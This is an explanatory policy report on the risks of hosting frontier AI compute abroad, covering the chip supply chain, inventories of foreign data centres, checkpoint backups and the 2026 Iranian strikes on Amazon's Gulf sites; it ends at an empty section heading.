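# Relying on foreign data centres and chip factories for frontier AI

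## What AI compute is and why countries place it abroad

AI compute is the processing capacity, mainly specialised chips in data centres, that companies and governments use to train and run AI models. Few countries have everything they need for it at home. One Taiwanese company makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and a growing share of the data centres that house them are in a different country from the companies or governments that depend on them. Governments that depend on foreign compute have to decide how much they can rely on it, and for which tasks. This decision is most pressing for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because armed forces and intelligence services have begun to use such models in their work.

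### From circuit drawing to model weights

The supply chain has nine main parts:

1. Chip design. A company such as Nvidia, in California, draws up a processor suited to the arithmetic of AI. Nvidia owns no chip factories.
2. The fab, a factory that makes chips. It prints the design onto silicon wafers layer by layer. For the leading AI chips the fab nearly always belongs to TSMC of Taiwan.
3. Advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory chips into one finished AI chip.
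4. High-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it.
5. The server, a cabinet-mounted machine that holds several AI chips along with ordinary processors, network cards and cooling.
6. The data centre, the building that houses the servers, by the thousand in the largest cases.
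7. Power. The biggest planned sites need gigawatts; one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.
8. The network. Links inside the building let thousands of chips work on one task, and fibre and undersea cables carry requests and answers to and from users.
9. Model weights, the numbers learned in training. Whoever copies them can run the model.

Chips and servers are shipped as goods and may cross several borders before they are used. A data centre stays where it is built, while a model's weights can be sent anywhere in minutes. A country can compete in frontier AI without owning every part of this system, as long as it keeps access to the parts it lacks. The United States leads the field, though its companies buy most of their chips from Taiwan. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that a country lacking chips, capital, energy, expertise or connectivity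 drops out of serious competition, which is too strong if it means that the country must own them all.

### Training and inference

To train a model, engineers start with random weights. They then feed in a batch of text, measure the error in the model's predictions, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce it, repeating these steps for weeks or months on many thousands of chips. Most of the chips need to be close together because they exchange results after every step. But no user is waiting for a response, so the site can be on another continent. The trained model is also easy to transfer. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which an ordinary ten-gigabit line can carry in under half an hour.

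Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions, and distance from the user delays them. Light in glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. New York and Abu Dhabi are some 11,000 kilometres apart, so a request and its answer together take at least 110 milliseconds to travel, and more in practice because cables do not run straight. That delay is awkward in a spoken conversation and may be unacceptable when controlling a machine. Nobody would notice it in a written answer that takes ten seconds to compose.

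*The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (Brookings, 2026) treats inference in general as sensitive to delay, and gives that as a reason for siting it near users. This reason holds for live services, but it is much weaker for a software agent that works unattended for hours, or for the inference that AI companies run in their own research, which the paper itself groups with the development of frontier models. These kinds of inference can run as far from users as training can.

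How much compute goes to training and how much to inference is uncertain. According to Brookings, the International Energy Agency (IEA) says AI's energy use has shifted decisively to inference, while the consultancy McKinsey expects inference to overtake training from 2027. In August 2025, the Electric Power Research Institute and the research group Epoch AI found the trend unclear, because higher demand might lead companies to train even larger models.

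### Chips made abroad and data centres hosted abroad

A country can depend on foreign compute by having its chips made abroad or its data centres hosted there, and the United States does both.

A country that relies on foreign fabs needs a continuing supply of new chips. If the supply stops, the chips already installed keep working, and the damage builds over months and years as replacements and additions fail to arrive. If the country relies on a foreign data centre, the host state (the country where the data centre stands) could shut off running capacity the same day. People in the host state also have physical access to the chips and to any weights on them. Moving to a new fab takes many years, because a leading one costs tens of billions of dollars and depends on skills that few engineers have. Moving a data centre is quicker if a site with power is available.

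Brookings researchers call the concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan a "useful, if imperfect, analogy" for what could happen to data centres. They doubt that hosting will ever become so concentrated, but they think large training clusters abroad could leave Washington with new commitments to defend the host countries and a dependence that it could not easily undo.

A single chip can involve dependence on both foreign factories and foreign data centres. An American company may design the chip, with a Taiwanese factory making it and a Korean firm supplying its memory. Another American company may then rent it in a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

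### What slows building at home

The usual explanation for foreign data centres is that the United States cannot build them fast enough at home, mainly because of limits on electricity supply. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* reports that data centres used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and that this share is projected to triple by 2028.

The grid has two separate waiting lists, which are often confused. One is for proposed power plants that would sell electricity. In a July 2026 study summarised by the American Public Power Association, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted 2,061 gigawatts of generation and storage on this list, down from a peak of nearly 2,600 at the end of 2023. S&P Global (2026), using its own data, counted 1,740 gigawatts as of June. Most proposals are never built, so these totals overstate the capacity that will be added. Only 13% of the capacity that developers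 requested between 2000 and 2020 was running by the end of 2025. The length of the wait is more informative. Berkeley Lab found that it exceeds five years from request to operation in the regions with data.

The other list consists of large users that want to buy electricity. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) reports that the Texas list had reached 474 gigawatts by August 2026, more than five times the highest demand the state's grid has ever met. Data centres accounted for about 90% of the total. The list cannot be a forecast, because the data-centre portion alone equals about a third of US generating capacity, which the Middle East Institute puts at roughly 1,250 gigawatts. But grid planners still have to work out which requests are real, and that takes time.

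Equipment is also in short supply. Large transformers raise the voltage of a power plant's output for long-distance transmission and lower it again near the user. In *Transformer troubles*, Wood Mackenzie estimated that US demand had grown since 2019 by 116% for power transformers and by 274% for the units that serve power plants. It put the supply of power transformers 30% below demand. In *Mind the gap*, the firm's analysts reported an average wait of 143 weeks for the power-plant units. pv magazine (2026), citing PwC analysts, described waits of up to four years for high-capacity transformers.

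Countries that build data centres at home still rely on foreign suppliers. Imports met 71% of American demand for large power transformers in 2023, according to a US International Trade Commission finding cited in Jesse Marks's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (AGSI, 2026). Marks adds that new White House restrictions on foreign grid equipment may lengthen the wait for transformers.

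Many people also oppose having data centres built near them. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found in March 2026 that 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their local area, 48% strongly, while 53% opposed a local nuclear plant. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reported 61% opposed in June and July, up from 49% in February and March.

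Those figures don't form a single series. The two polls differed by 22 points at nearly the same time in spring, and one likely reason is that Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed the idea, which a quarter did in summer. The 12-point rise between Annenberg's polls is better evidence that opposition is growing. A campaign to make AI more popular would probably not reduce that opposition much. Opinion of AI in general hardly changed over those months, and heavy users of AI opposed a local data centre about as often as people who never used it. Half of the opponents whom Gallup asked for reasons mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy.

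Opposition to data centres has reached governors. On 14 July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a statewide moratorium, which lasts one year. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes it as a halt to new projects that need more than 50 megawatts, and counts 14 state legislatures with bills to restrict data centres. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reported that some advocates of AI feared other Democrats would follow.

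In Texas, Republican governor Greg Abbott stopped new grid connections for data centres in August pending an audit, then stopped their environmental permits in September (DCD, *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*, 2026). Regulators resumed the permits in November. By then Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws (Emily Foxhall of the Texas Tribune, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, The Gilmer Mirror, 2026). The grid operator plans to report its full audit findings on 10 December. A developer choosing a site in Texas this autumn could not have known which rules would apply by spring.

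These constraints cause delay and uncertainty, but they don't impose a fixed limit. AGSI cites an IEA estimate that grid constraints could delay around 20% of planned data-centre projects worldwide. Brookings notes that the United States still brings power to new sites faster than almost any other country, and that its developers lead most others in building dedicated power plants beside their data centres, which avoids the wait for a grid connection. Those plants need gas turbines, which are also scarce.

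### What foreign sites offer

If American sites get power comparatively quickly, delays at home cannot be the only reason to build abroad. The Gulf states offer the most complete alternative. The six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council hold 21.4% of the world's natural gas reserves and four of the ten largest sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment pools), according to the Middle East Institute. Undersea cables between Asia, Europe and Africa already pass through the region.

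CSIS also cites lighter regulation and Emirati and Saudi proposals for "digital embassies", which would keep a foreign government's or company's data under the law of its owner's home country while it is stored in the Gulf. Brookings stresses money, since several frontier developers depend on private capital and Gulf funds have invested in AI infrastructure. A host that supplies both cash and electricity is attractive to a company that needs both, even if the power alone would not justify the move.

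How much the United States needs data centres in the Gulf is in dispute. CSIS describes the Gulf states as increasingly indispensable to AI's expansion, and the Middle East Institute argues that building at home cannot meet demand on its own. Yet the institute, which favours a large Gulf build-out, expects the region to take only 5–10% of new AI chips worldwide over the next decade. The region also generated only about 756 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, less than the 945 that the IEA expects the world's data centres to use in 2030. On these figures, the Gulf is a useful supplement, but most American capacity will have to be built elsewhere. Both think tanks made their arguments before Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the region in March 2026.

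### Three cases

American companies in the Gulf are the best-documented case. After President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans that include Stargate UAE, a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi built on American technology. At full power, it would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year, or 6% of the electricity the six Gulf states generated in 2023. In late 2025 the US government approved exports of advanced Nvidia chips to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, subject to security and reporting conditions that CSIS describes as strict. The two sides depend on each other because the American companies want power and capital, and the Gulf states cannot fill their data centres without American chips.

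Allies of the United States, such as Britain, Germany and Japan, are in a different position. Much of the compute they use is on their own territory, so the relying state (the country whose important AI work depends on compute it does not fully control) is also the host. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google own a large part of the cloud capacity, which customers rent over a network, and Nvidia designs most of the AI chips inside. The Middle East Institute estimates that the United States buys about as much cloud compute as the rest of the world combined. An ally in this position faces little risk from a foreign host government, but it is exposed to the decisions of American companies and to American law, including the export rules that determine who may buy the chips.

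Chinese companies that rent chips in South-East Asia have the opposite problem from American ones. China has plenty of electricity, having added more than 210 gigawatts of solar capacity in the first half of 2025 alone, according to the Middle East Institute. But it has too few advanced chips, because its own fabs lag and US export rules restrict what Nvidia may sell there. Chinese AI companies, including TikTok's owner ByteDance, have therefore turned to data centres in Malaysia and neighbouring countries, where they rent Nvidia chips by remote access, using them over a network without possessing them. This arrangement suits training well, because training can be done at a distance and the finished weights are easy to send home. The access lasts only as long as the host government, the data centre's operator and, indirectly, the US government allow it.

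## Listing what lies abroad, who controls it and what runs on it

A ministry that uses AI often does not know which data centre it runs in. The ministry buys the service from a software company, which rents servers from a cloud provider, which may move the work between data centres. An inventory of foreign compute should therefore start with a list of the ministry's AI tasks. The ministry then finds the contract behind each task, asks the provider which data centres may serve it, and establishes who owns them and which chips they contain. Starting from a map of data centres would identify the well-known sites but might miss a tax office chatbot that runs in another country.

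### What to record for each site

The simplest entry is the country where a building stands, which shows whose police can enter it and whose grid powers it. Ownership is harder to establish. In Epoch AI's public dataset *AI Chip Owners*, some chips listed under a technology company may partly belong to the data centre's developer or outside investors. The building and the chips can also have different owners, so the inventory needs a separate ownership entry for each.

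The operator is the company that runs the data centre. Its staff hold the administrator accounts and can stop a customer's work, which gives the operator more day-to-day control than the owner has. The tenant is the customer whose AI work runs there. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of their compute from cloud companies. Tenants can have tenants of their own. According to Epoch, Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers.

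The inventory needs to list both the designer and the fab for each chip, because the designer supplies software updates for chips already in use and the fab makes new ones.

The other entries determine which laws apply. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, describe two principles of international law that give a state jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over its own nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. A data centre in Germany with an American operator therefore comes under both German and American law. US export rules can also apply, because they cover American-designed chips in other countries. Richardson and colleagues warn that a legal claim does not guarantee control, which also depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments.

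The inventory should also separate running sites from announced ones. In the same study, 12% of projects had had a serious setback, such as a delay or cancellation.

Public sources will fill only part of this list. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements and social media, then estimates their capacity from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, its database covered 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Tenants are harder to identify than buildings because satellite images don't show who rents the capacity. A government will have to ask its suppliers for this information, and it can make an answer a condition of purchase.

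### What "sovereign" means at each layer

Governments often call a data centre sovereign because it is on their soil. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a study by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu from the Oxford Internet Institute and Aalto University, divides sovereignty into three questions: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the AI chips, or accelerators.

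The OECD paper *The geography of AI compute* describes how researchers counted the cloud regions of nine providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe, which together have about 70% of the world market. A cloud region is a cluster of linked data centres that a provider offers as one location. The researchers went through the providers' websites and customer interfaces and noted which types of AI chip each region offers.

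ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 regions offered AI chips. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, of which 24 had chips suitable for training and nine had chips suitable only for inference. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* gives the count by provider.

| Cloud regions with AI chips | United States | China | Europe |
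|---|---|---|---|
| On its territory | 26 | 22 | 27 (EU only) |
| Run by its companies, anywhere | 87 | 39 | 6 |

The EU had the most of these regions, with 27, but European companies ran the fewest, with only six in total. American or Chinese companies must therefore have run at least 21 of the regions in the EU. At least 61 of the American companies' 87 regions were outside the United States.

Nearly every country depends on American suppliers for AI chips. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs* puts American chipmakers' share of the world's AI accelerators at over 95% and lists the United States and China as the only countries with domestic suppliers. If that percentage comes from the Oxford census, it is at most a share of regions rather than of chips, because the researchers recorded which chips each region offered but not how many.

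The United States passes all three of the Oxford tests but would fail a fourth about chip factories. China comes closer to doing everything at home, but has much less computing capacity as a result. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, runs on the company's own Ascend chips and has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch also expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and Huawei's future output depends partly on foreign memory.

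Cloud companies now sell "sovereign" products to governments that worry about these dependencies. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) surveyed offers from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and found that they can increase domestic control but often rearrange a customer's dependencies instead of removing them. Buyers should ask which layer "sovereign" refers to, because a product that keeps data in the country under an American operator may satisfy a privacy regulator but offers little to a government that fears American sanctions.

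### How the world's AI compute is spread

The Oxford census gives a large region and a small one the same weight. It also leaves out private clusters, government supercomputers and smaller local clouds. Epoch has tried to measure quantity instead, using customs records and domestic production data to estimate where AI chips go. In October 2026 it reported that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there, leaving about 18% for the rest of the world.

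The United States had 20% of the cloud regions with AI chips in the census, but it has received 72% of the compute. A country can therefore appear on a map of AI hubs but host too little capacity to train a large model or to replace a foreign site that closes.

Ownership is just as concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The share of compute located in the United States is similar, but it is a different measure because these companies also own data centres abroad. Epoch's ownership figures exclude smuggled chips, which by its median estimate made up about a third of China's compute.

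Richardson and colleagues collected public information on the operators of 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total investment value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of value was 56%. Domestic operators accounted for 11% of the total value. The researchers could not identify an operator for another 36% of the value, so the American share may well be higher.

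They then estimated how much of the world's compute the US government could claim jurisdiction over. They took an industry estimate that 54% of capacity is in the United States and added 48% of the remaining 46%, which gives 76%. For AI data centres, the same method gives 80%. Epoch's newer location figures give about 82%, if American companies operate 56% of the AI compute outside the United States and China, and none inside China. All these numbers are rough, because investment is an imperfect proxy for compute and the researchers stopped collecting data in 2024, before the Gulf agreements.

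These figures mean that a foreign location often leaves Washington with some legal hold over the operator.

### Grading the work

Frontier developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. The rest does many kinds of work, much of which could fail without causing much harm. Brookings researchers therefore ask which work may go to which jurisdiction, and on what conditions, rather than whether AI infrastructure in general belongs abroad. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act takes a similar approach. According to Tech Policy Press, it has four tiers of sovereignty, with requirements for European ownership and location that depend on how sensitive the infrastructure is.

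To answer the Brookings question, a planner has to grade each kind of work by how much harm theft, corruption or interruption would do. Corruption here means secretly changing the data, the model or its answers. Brookings plans to rank such risks in later papers. Until then, a planner could start from rough judgements like these and adjust them to the case.

| Work | Theft | Corruption | Interruption | Outage it can bear |
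|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | Very high | Very high | Low at first, high after months | Weeks |
| Research inference | Very high | High | Medium | Days |
| Public services | Medium | High | Depends on the service | Minutes for emergency calls, weeks for routine letters |
| Military and intelligence use | Very high | Very high | Very high during operations | Minutes to hours in operations, months for long-term studies |

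Frontier training ranks high for theft risk because a thief who copies the weights late in a run gets most of what the developer paid for. A hidden fault in those weights would spread to every product that uses the model. An outage does less damage at first, because a developer that loses two weeks finishes about two weeks late. But Epoch estimates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the industry's largest site could be twice as big by the time a developer recovered from a seven-month outage at its main site.

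In research inference, a developer uses its own models to write code, run experiments and produce training data. The newest unreleased models may do this work, so theft would be about as damaging as in training. Corrupted results could enter the next model's training data, where engineers would struggle to trace them. If the developer has spare chips elsewhere, it can move the work within days.

Public services differ too much to share a single grade. A failure would disrupt ambulance dispatch within minutes, whereas a pension office could wait a few weeks to send its letters. Many services use commercial models that also run at other sites, so a thief would mainly want citizens' records. Corruption of these systems could do more damage than a breakdown, because officials may act on wrong answers for months before anyone notices.

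Armed forces and intelligence agencies face the worst combination of secrecy and outage risks. Even their questions are secret, because they show what analysts are looking for. War may also cause an outage just when they need the system most. Amazon's cloud services in the Gulf were still disrupted in September 2026, six months after the Iranian strikes, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Most peacetime cloud outages last hours, and a military planner who assumed the same in such a case would badly underestimate the disruption.

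The inventory should name the fallback for each task and give the date someone last tried it, because the fallback matters as much as the task. A hospital that loses access to a foreign site may cope for weeks if it has a smaller model on its own servers or staff who can still do the job by hand, but it might have trouble by the evening if it has neither.

### How checkpoints limit the cost of an interruption

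Training can survive an interruption because the software regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the model's weights, the running averages used to adjust them and a record of how far training has progressed. After a failure, engineers load the latest checkpoint and continue from there. They need checkpoints even in peacetime, because training runs on thousands of chips are often interrupted. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024 on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. The chips still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

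A failure at a random moment destroys, on average, half the work done between two checkpoints. Saving more often reduces that loss, but each save can take time away from training. A common approximation for the best interval between saves is √(2*sM*), where *s* is the time a save takes and *M* is the average time between failures. With a one-minute save and a failure every 180 minutes, the best interval is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes. A typical failure then destroys roughly ten minutes of work, and restarting takes additional time.

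That calculation covers broken chips. If a missile destroys the whole site or the host government closes it, a checkpoint stored there is no help, so the developer needs a recent copy somewhere else. A full checkpoint is larger than the finished model, at around 14 bytes per weight in a common setup. For a model with a trillion weights, that is 14 terabytes, which would take just over three hours to send over a ten-gigabit-per-second line. A developer could therefore keep a copy at home that is less than a day old. Each extra copy gives thieves another target, so the second site needs protection as strong as the first.

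The developer also needs chips to resume training on. Suppose a 90-day run loses its site on day 60. With a recent copy of the model, the developer needs another 30 days on a cluster of the same size, but about 120 days on one a quarter as large. A planner who is told that training "can restart anywhere" should ask where, on how many chips, and who is using those chips now.

Older checkpoints are also worth keeping. If engineers discover that someone tampered with a run, they can go back to a copy from before the tampering, provided they can work out when it happened. A live service needs a second site with the model already loaded, because stored checkpoints don't help users who need answers now.

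### Three sites in the inventory

Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, though many people use the name for the whole site. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls the whole site the UAE–US AI Campus and reports that G42 leads the consortium building it with American partners. A Reuters report in The Straits Times puts the cost of Stargate UAE at $30 billion and lists the partners as OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so the owner and the host government are hard to treat as separate parties.

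Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that Khazna, G42's data-centre company, has finished the two buildings that will hold the campus's first 200 megawatts and is now commissioning the facility (testing it before use). Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported the completion on 8 December 2026, with a photo caption that calls the first phase complete. The 2025 announcement used "phase 1" for a full gigawatt, so an accurate inventory would show 200 megawatts in commissioning and no confirmed capacity in service. Nvidia's current chips draw about 1.4 kilowatts each, and Epoch's rule of thumb is that a site needs roughly twice the power its chips draw. On those figures, 200 megawatts would run about 70,000 chips.

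The AWS European Sovereign Cloud in Germany belongs to Amazon, which runs it through German subsidiaries with staff who live in the EU. Tech Policy Press calls this kind of offer "sovereignty as a service". Deutsche Telekom's Industrial AI Cloud, also in Germany, has a European operator but runs on thousands of Nvidia chips.

| | Stargate UAE | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Industrial AI Cloud |
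|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Abu Dhabi | Brandenburg, Germany | Munich, Germany |
| Owner | G42, through Khazna (buildings) | Amazon | Deutsche Telekom and partners |
| Operator | OpenAI and Oracle, as announced in 2025 | Amazon's German subsidiaries | Deutsche Telekom |
| Chip designer | Nvidia | Nvidia and Amazon | Nvidia |
| Main fab | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC |
| Tenants | OpenAI and Emirati users | Public bodies and regulated companies | Mainly European industry |
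| Laws | UAE law, and US law through operators and chips | German and EU law, and US law through Amazon and chips | German and EU law, and US export rules through chips |
| Status | First 200 MW in commissioning | Running | Running |

For a German ministry, choosing a Deutsche Telekom data centre over an Amazon one changes the owner, the operator and the reach of American law. Both sites still depend on chips designed in America and made in Taiwan. The ministry would also have to check the provider's corporate ties, because Deutsche Telekom controls T-Mobile US, which may give American courts jurisdiction over part of the group.

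The entry for Stargate UAE will need more updating than the other two. After the Iranian attacks, the Emirati authorities are considering spreading the later phases over several sites, each of which would need its own row. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the finished cluster could connect every UAE government agency to the most advanced models, which would make the UAE a relying state as well as the host.

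For Washington, the most important missing entry is the kind of work OpenAI will run there. If the cluster answers questions from users in the Gulf with models already on sale, an outage would cost revenue and inconvenience customers, though OpenAI could serve many of them more slowly from elsewhere. Training its next frontier model there would put unreleased weights on a site that belongs to a company under the host's national security adviser. Published accounts include the partners and the megawatts but not which kind of work is planned. American officials would have to find this out from OpenAI before they could decide what conditions the site needs.

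## Judging how a foreign site would fare under attack

The best evidence of how a foreign data centre fares in wartime comes from Amazon's sites in the Gulf, which Iran attacked several times in 2026. Governments and companies can use this case to judge other sites. They need to know why someone might attack a site, how long an outage would last, what protection is realistic, and whether the same war could reach the backup.

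### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE. Another drone came down near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it.

In its first notice, quoted by 404 Media, Amazon said only that "objects" had struck a data centre and started a fire. The fire service then cut the building's power, including its generators. The next day Amazon blamed drones and reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting. The outages affected banking, payments and delivery apps across the region, according to Fortune (2026).

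Amazon designed these sites to survive the loss of a building. It divides each cloud region into availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres, so that a customer with copies in two zones can keep working if one fails. The March strikes disrupted two of the UAE region's three zones. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline.

Amazon's forecasts became more pessimistic. In early March it expected recovery "to be prolonged" (Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). On 30 April it said repairs in the UAE would take several months, and it had already suspended billing there (Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*).

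On 15 September, six and a half months after the first strikes, Amazon announced that all data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three UAE zones, was permanently lost (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). It was still working on the other two UAE zones. Amazon promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, so that region will probably be out of service for at least nine months.

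By September Iran had attacked Bahrain again. A ceasefire agreed on 17 June collapsed in July, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), and late that month Iran's Revolutionary Guard, a branch of its armed forces, twice claimed to have hit an Amazon data centre there. It said it had "destroyed" the building. Independent evidence supports a weaker claim. Bloomberg found damage at two sites in satellite images, but *Iran hits two Amazon data centers in Bahrain with cruise missiles* (Drecksler, 2026) notes that the images did not show how severe it was. Amazon declined to comment.

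The Bahrain region was already offline, so the July attack can have interrupted few customers, if any. But it could have destroyed equipment that engineers hoped to repair. An estimate of recovery time based on a single strike and undisturbed repairs will be too short if the war goes on. An AI campus might take longer to restore than Amazon's general-purpose sites, because replacement AI chips are scarce.

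### Iran's stated reasons

After the March strikes, Iran's Fars news agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because it might have been supporting American military and intelligence activity. The US military does use Amazon's cloud. Fortune reported that the military used it to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence functions, but it is not publicly known whether any of that work took place in the Gulf.

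The Guard has also given reasons for its attacks that have little to do with what the data centres did. It described one attack on Amazon in Bahrain as retaliation for assassinations, according to Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. It said the July attack was a response to American strikes on a nuclear plant under construction, though it also called the target an "intelligence data centre" in a statement carried by NDTV's *Iran Claims It Attacked Amazon Data Centre In Bahrain*.

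If military tenants attract attacks, a civilian tenant should at least ask who else rents at a site, and can reduce its risk by choosing one without them. This won't protect it from retaliation for events elsewhere, when an attacker may want to hit any valuable American asset within reach. The military ties that make a host state a dependable partner for Washington can also make its territory a target. An assessment of the host therefore has to cover the wars its allies might fight as well as its own.

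### The threat to Stargate UAE and the redesign

On 3 April, Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari of the Guard released a video that showed Stargate UAE from above and threatened to destroy it. The Next Web (2026) reported that the threat was conditional on American attacks on Iranian civilian infrastructure. Iran had also named 18 technology companies as targets, including Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and G42, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*. All four are partners in the project.

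Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) argued that the video was more than rhetoric, because the Guard had already struck commercial data centres. The campus is also near an air base that hosts American troops and has been attacked by Iran, so a weapon aimed at one could hit the other.

In September, Reuters reported that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus. Its account, published in The Straits Times, relied on six unnamed people, including an American official and a Western diplomat. Four of them said the five-gigawatt campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country, and that the authorities were considering putting some underground. The most sensitive facilities, such as those holding military data, might go inside mountains. Other measures under discussion included interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup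 power and cooling.

G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned but that the project's details were under continuous review. It did not confirm or deny that the later phases would move. Reuters' sources also expected the first phase to continue, with some changes to protect it from air attack. G42's account differs from theirs on the other four gigawatts if "as planned" covers those too.

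In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described one campus in Abu Dhabi. Telecompaper reported that preparations for the next phase had begun by 8 December. Nagraj reported that Khazna was also about to deliver a separate 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, another emirate. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan, so the location of the remaining four gigawatts is best treated as undecided.

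### What hardening and air defence can do

A large data centre is hard to hide. It covers a wide area, takes months or years to build in view of satellites, and gives off nearly all the electricity it uses as heat. It also stops working without power or cooling, even if every chip is intact.

A site depends heavily on infrastructure outside its perimeter. At full size, the Emirati campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Backup generators can keep a site running through a short power failure. During a long one, a campus of that size would depend on power plants and lines that also serve homes and hospitals, and a government might have to choose between supplying the campus and supplying them.

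Hardening works best against limited damage. Reinforced walls can protect a building from debris or a near miss like the one in Bahrain, though they may not survive a direct hit by a large missile. Fire barriers and separate power and cooling for each hall can keep a fire in one from shutting down the others. Underground halls protect the chips better, but they need electricity and data connections and a way to release heat, so some equipment remains on the surface. A site inside a mountain is therefore more practical for a small amount of military work than for several gigawatts of commercial computing.

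Air defence can stop an entire attack. On 28 July 2026, the US military said it had intercepted every ballistic missile in an Iranian salvo (Finley, 2026, *The US says it thwarted an Iranian missile attack*). But Iran had aimed that salvo at American forces, so the result is weak evidence of how well a commercial site would be defended. In March, drones reached two of Amazon's sites in the UAE.

Even a very good defence lets something through if attacks continue. If it has a 95% chance of stopping each drone, independently of the others, its chance of stopping all of 20 drones is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Interceptors also tend to cost far more than cheap drones, and stocks run down. Brookings researchers therefore doubt that hardening and air defence would reliably protect a site against sustained drone swarms or the loss of the surrounding power supply.

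A negotiated agreement with the host state cannot guarantee a site's physical safety. A host can promise to station defences at a data centre, but in a war it will also have to protect cities, airports and military bases. A relying state should ask what priority the data centre would get when interceptors run short, and who would pay for stronger defences, since these add to the cost of building there.

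### Cable cuts

An undamaged site can still be useless to people abroad if they cannot connect to it. Most international data travels through undersea cables, many of which share a few narrow routes. In 2024, damage to four cables in the Red Sea disrupted roughly a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East, according to CSIS. Yemen's Houthi movement denied accusations that it had cut them. Ships also break cables accidentally by dragging their anchors.

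After such a cut, the chips keep running, and users in the host country may notice little. Network operators redirect foreign traffic through other cables or over land, which makes connections slower and more crowded. If those routes fail too, a live service for users abroad stops.

Training can continue without a link to the outside world, but the developer needs one to send backups home. If a cable cut reduces the available speed from ten gigabits per second to one, the 14-terabyte checkpoint in the earlier example takes 31 hours to send instead of three, so the developer can no longer send one every day. A later strike on the site would then destroy more work than the developer had planned for.

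Two network companies may use the same cable, or cables that run side by side, so a tenant buying capacity from both has to ask for the physical routes to check that they are separate. It should also assume that cable repairs will take longer in wartime, since repair ships need safe waters. A satellite link would be too slow for transferring large checkpoints, but it could let staff at home monitor the site and save or stop a training run.

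### Spreading capacity over several sites

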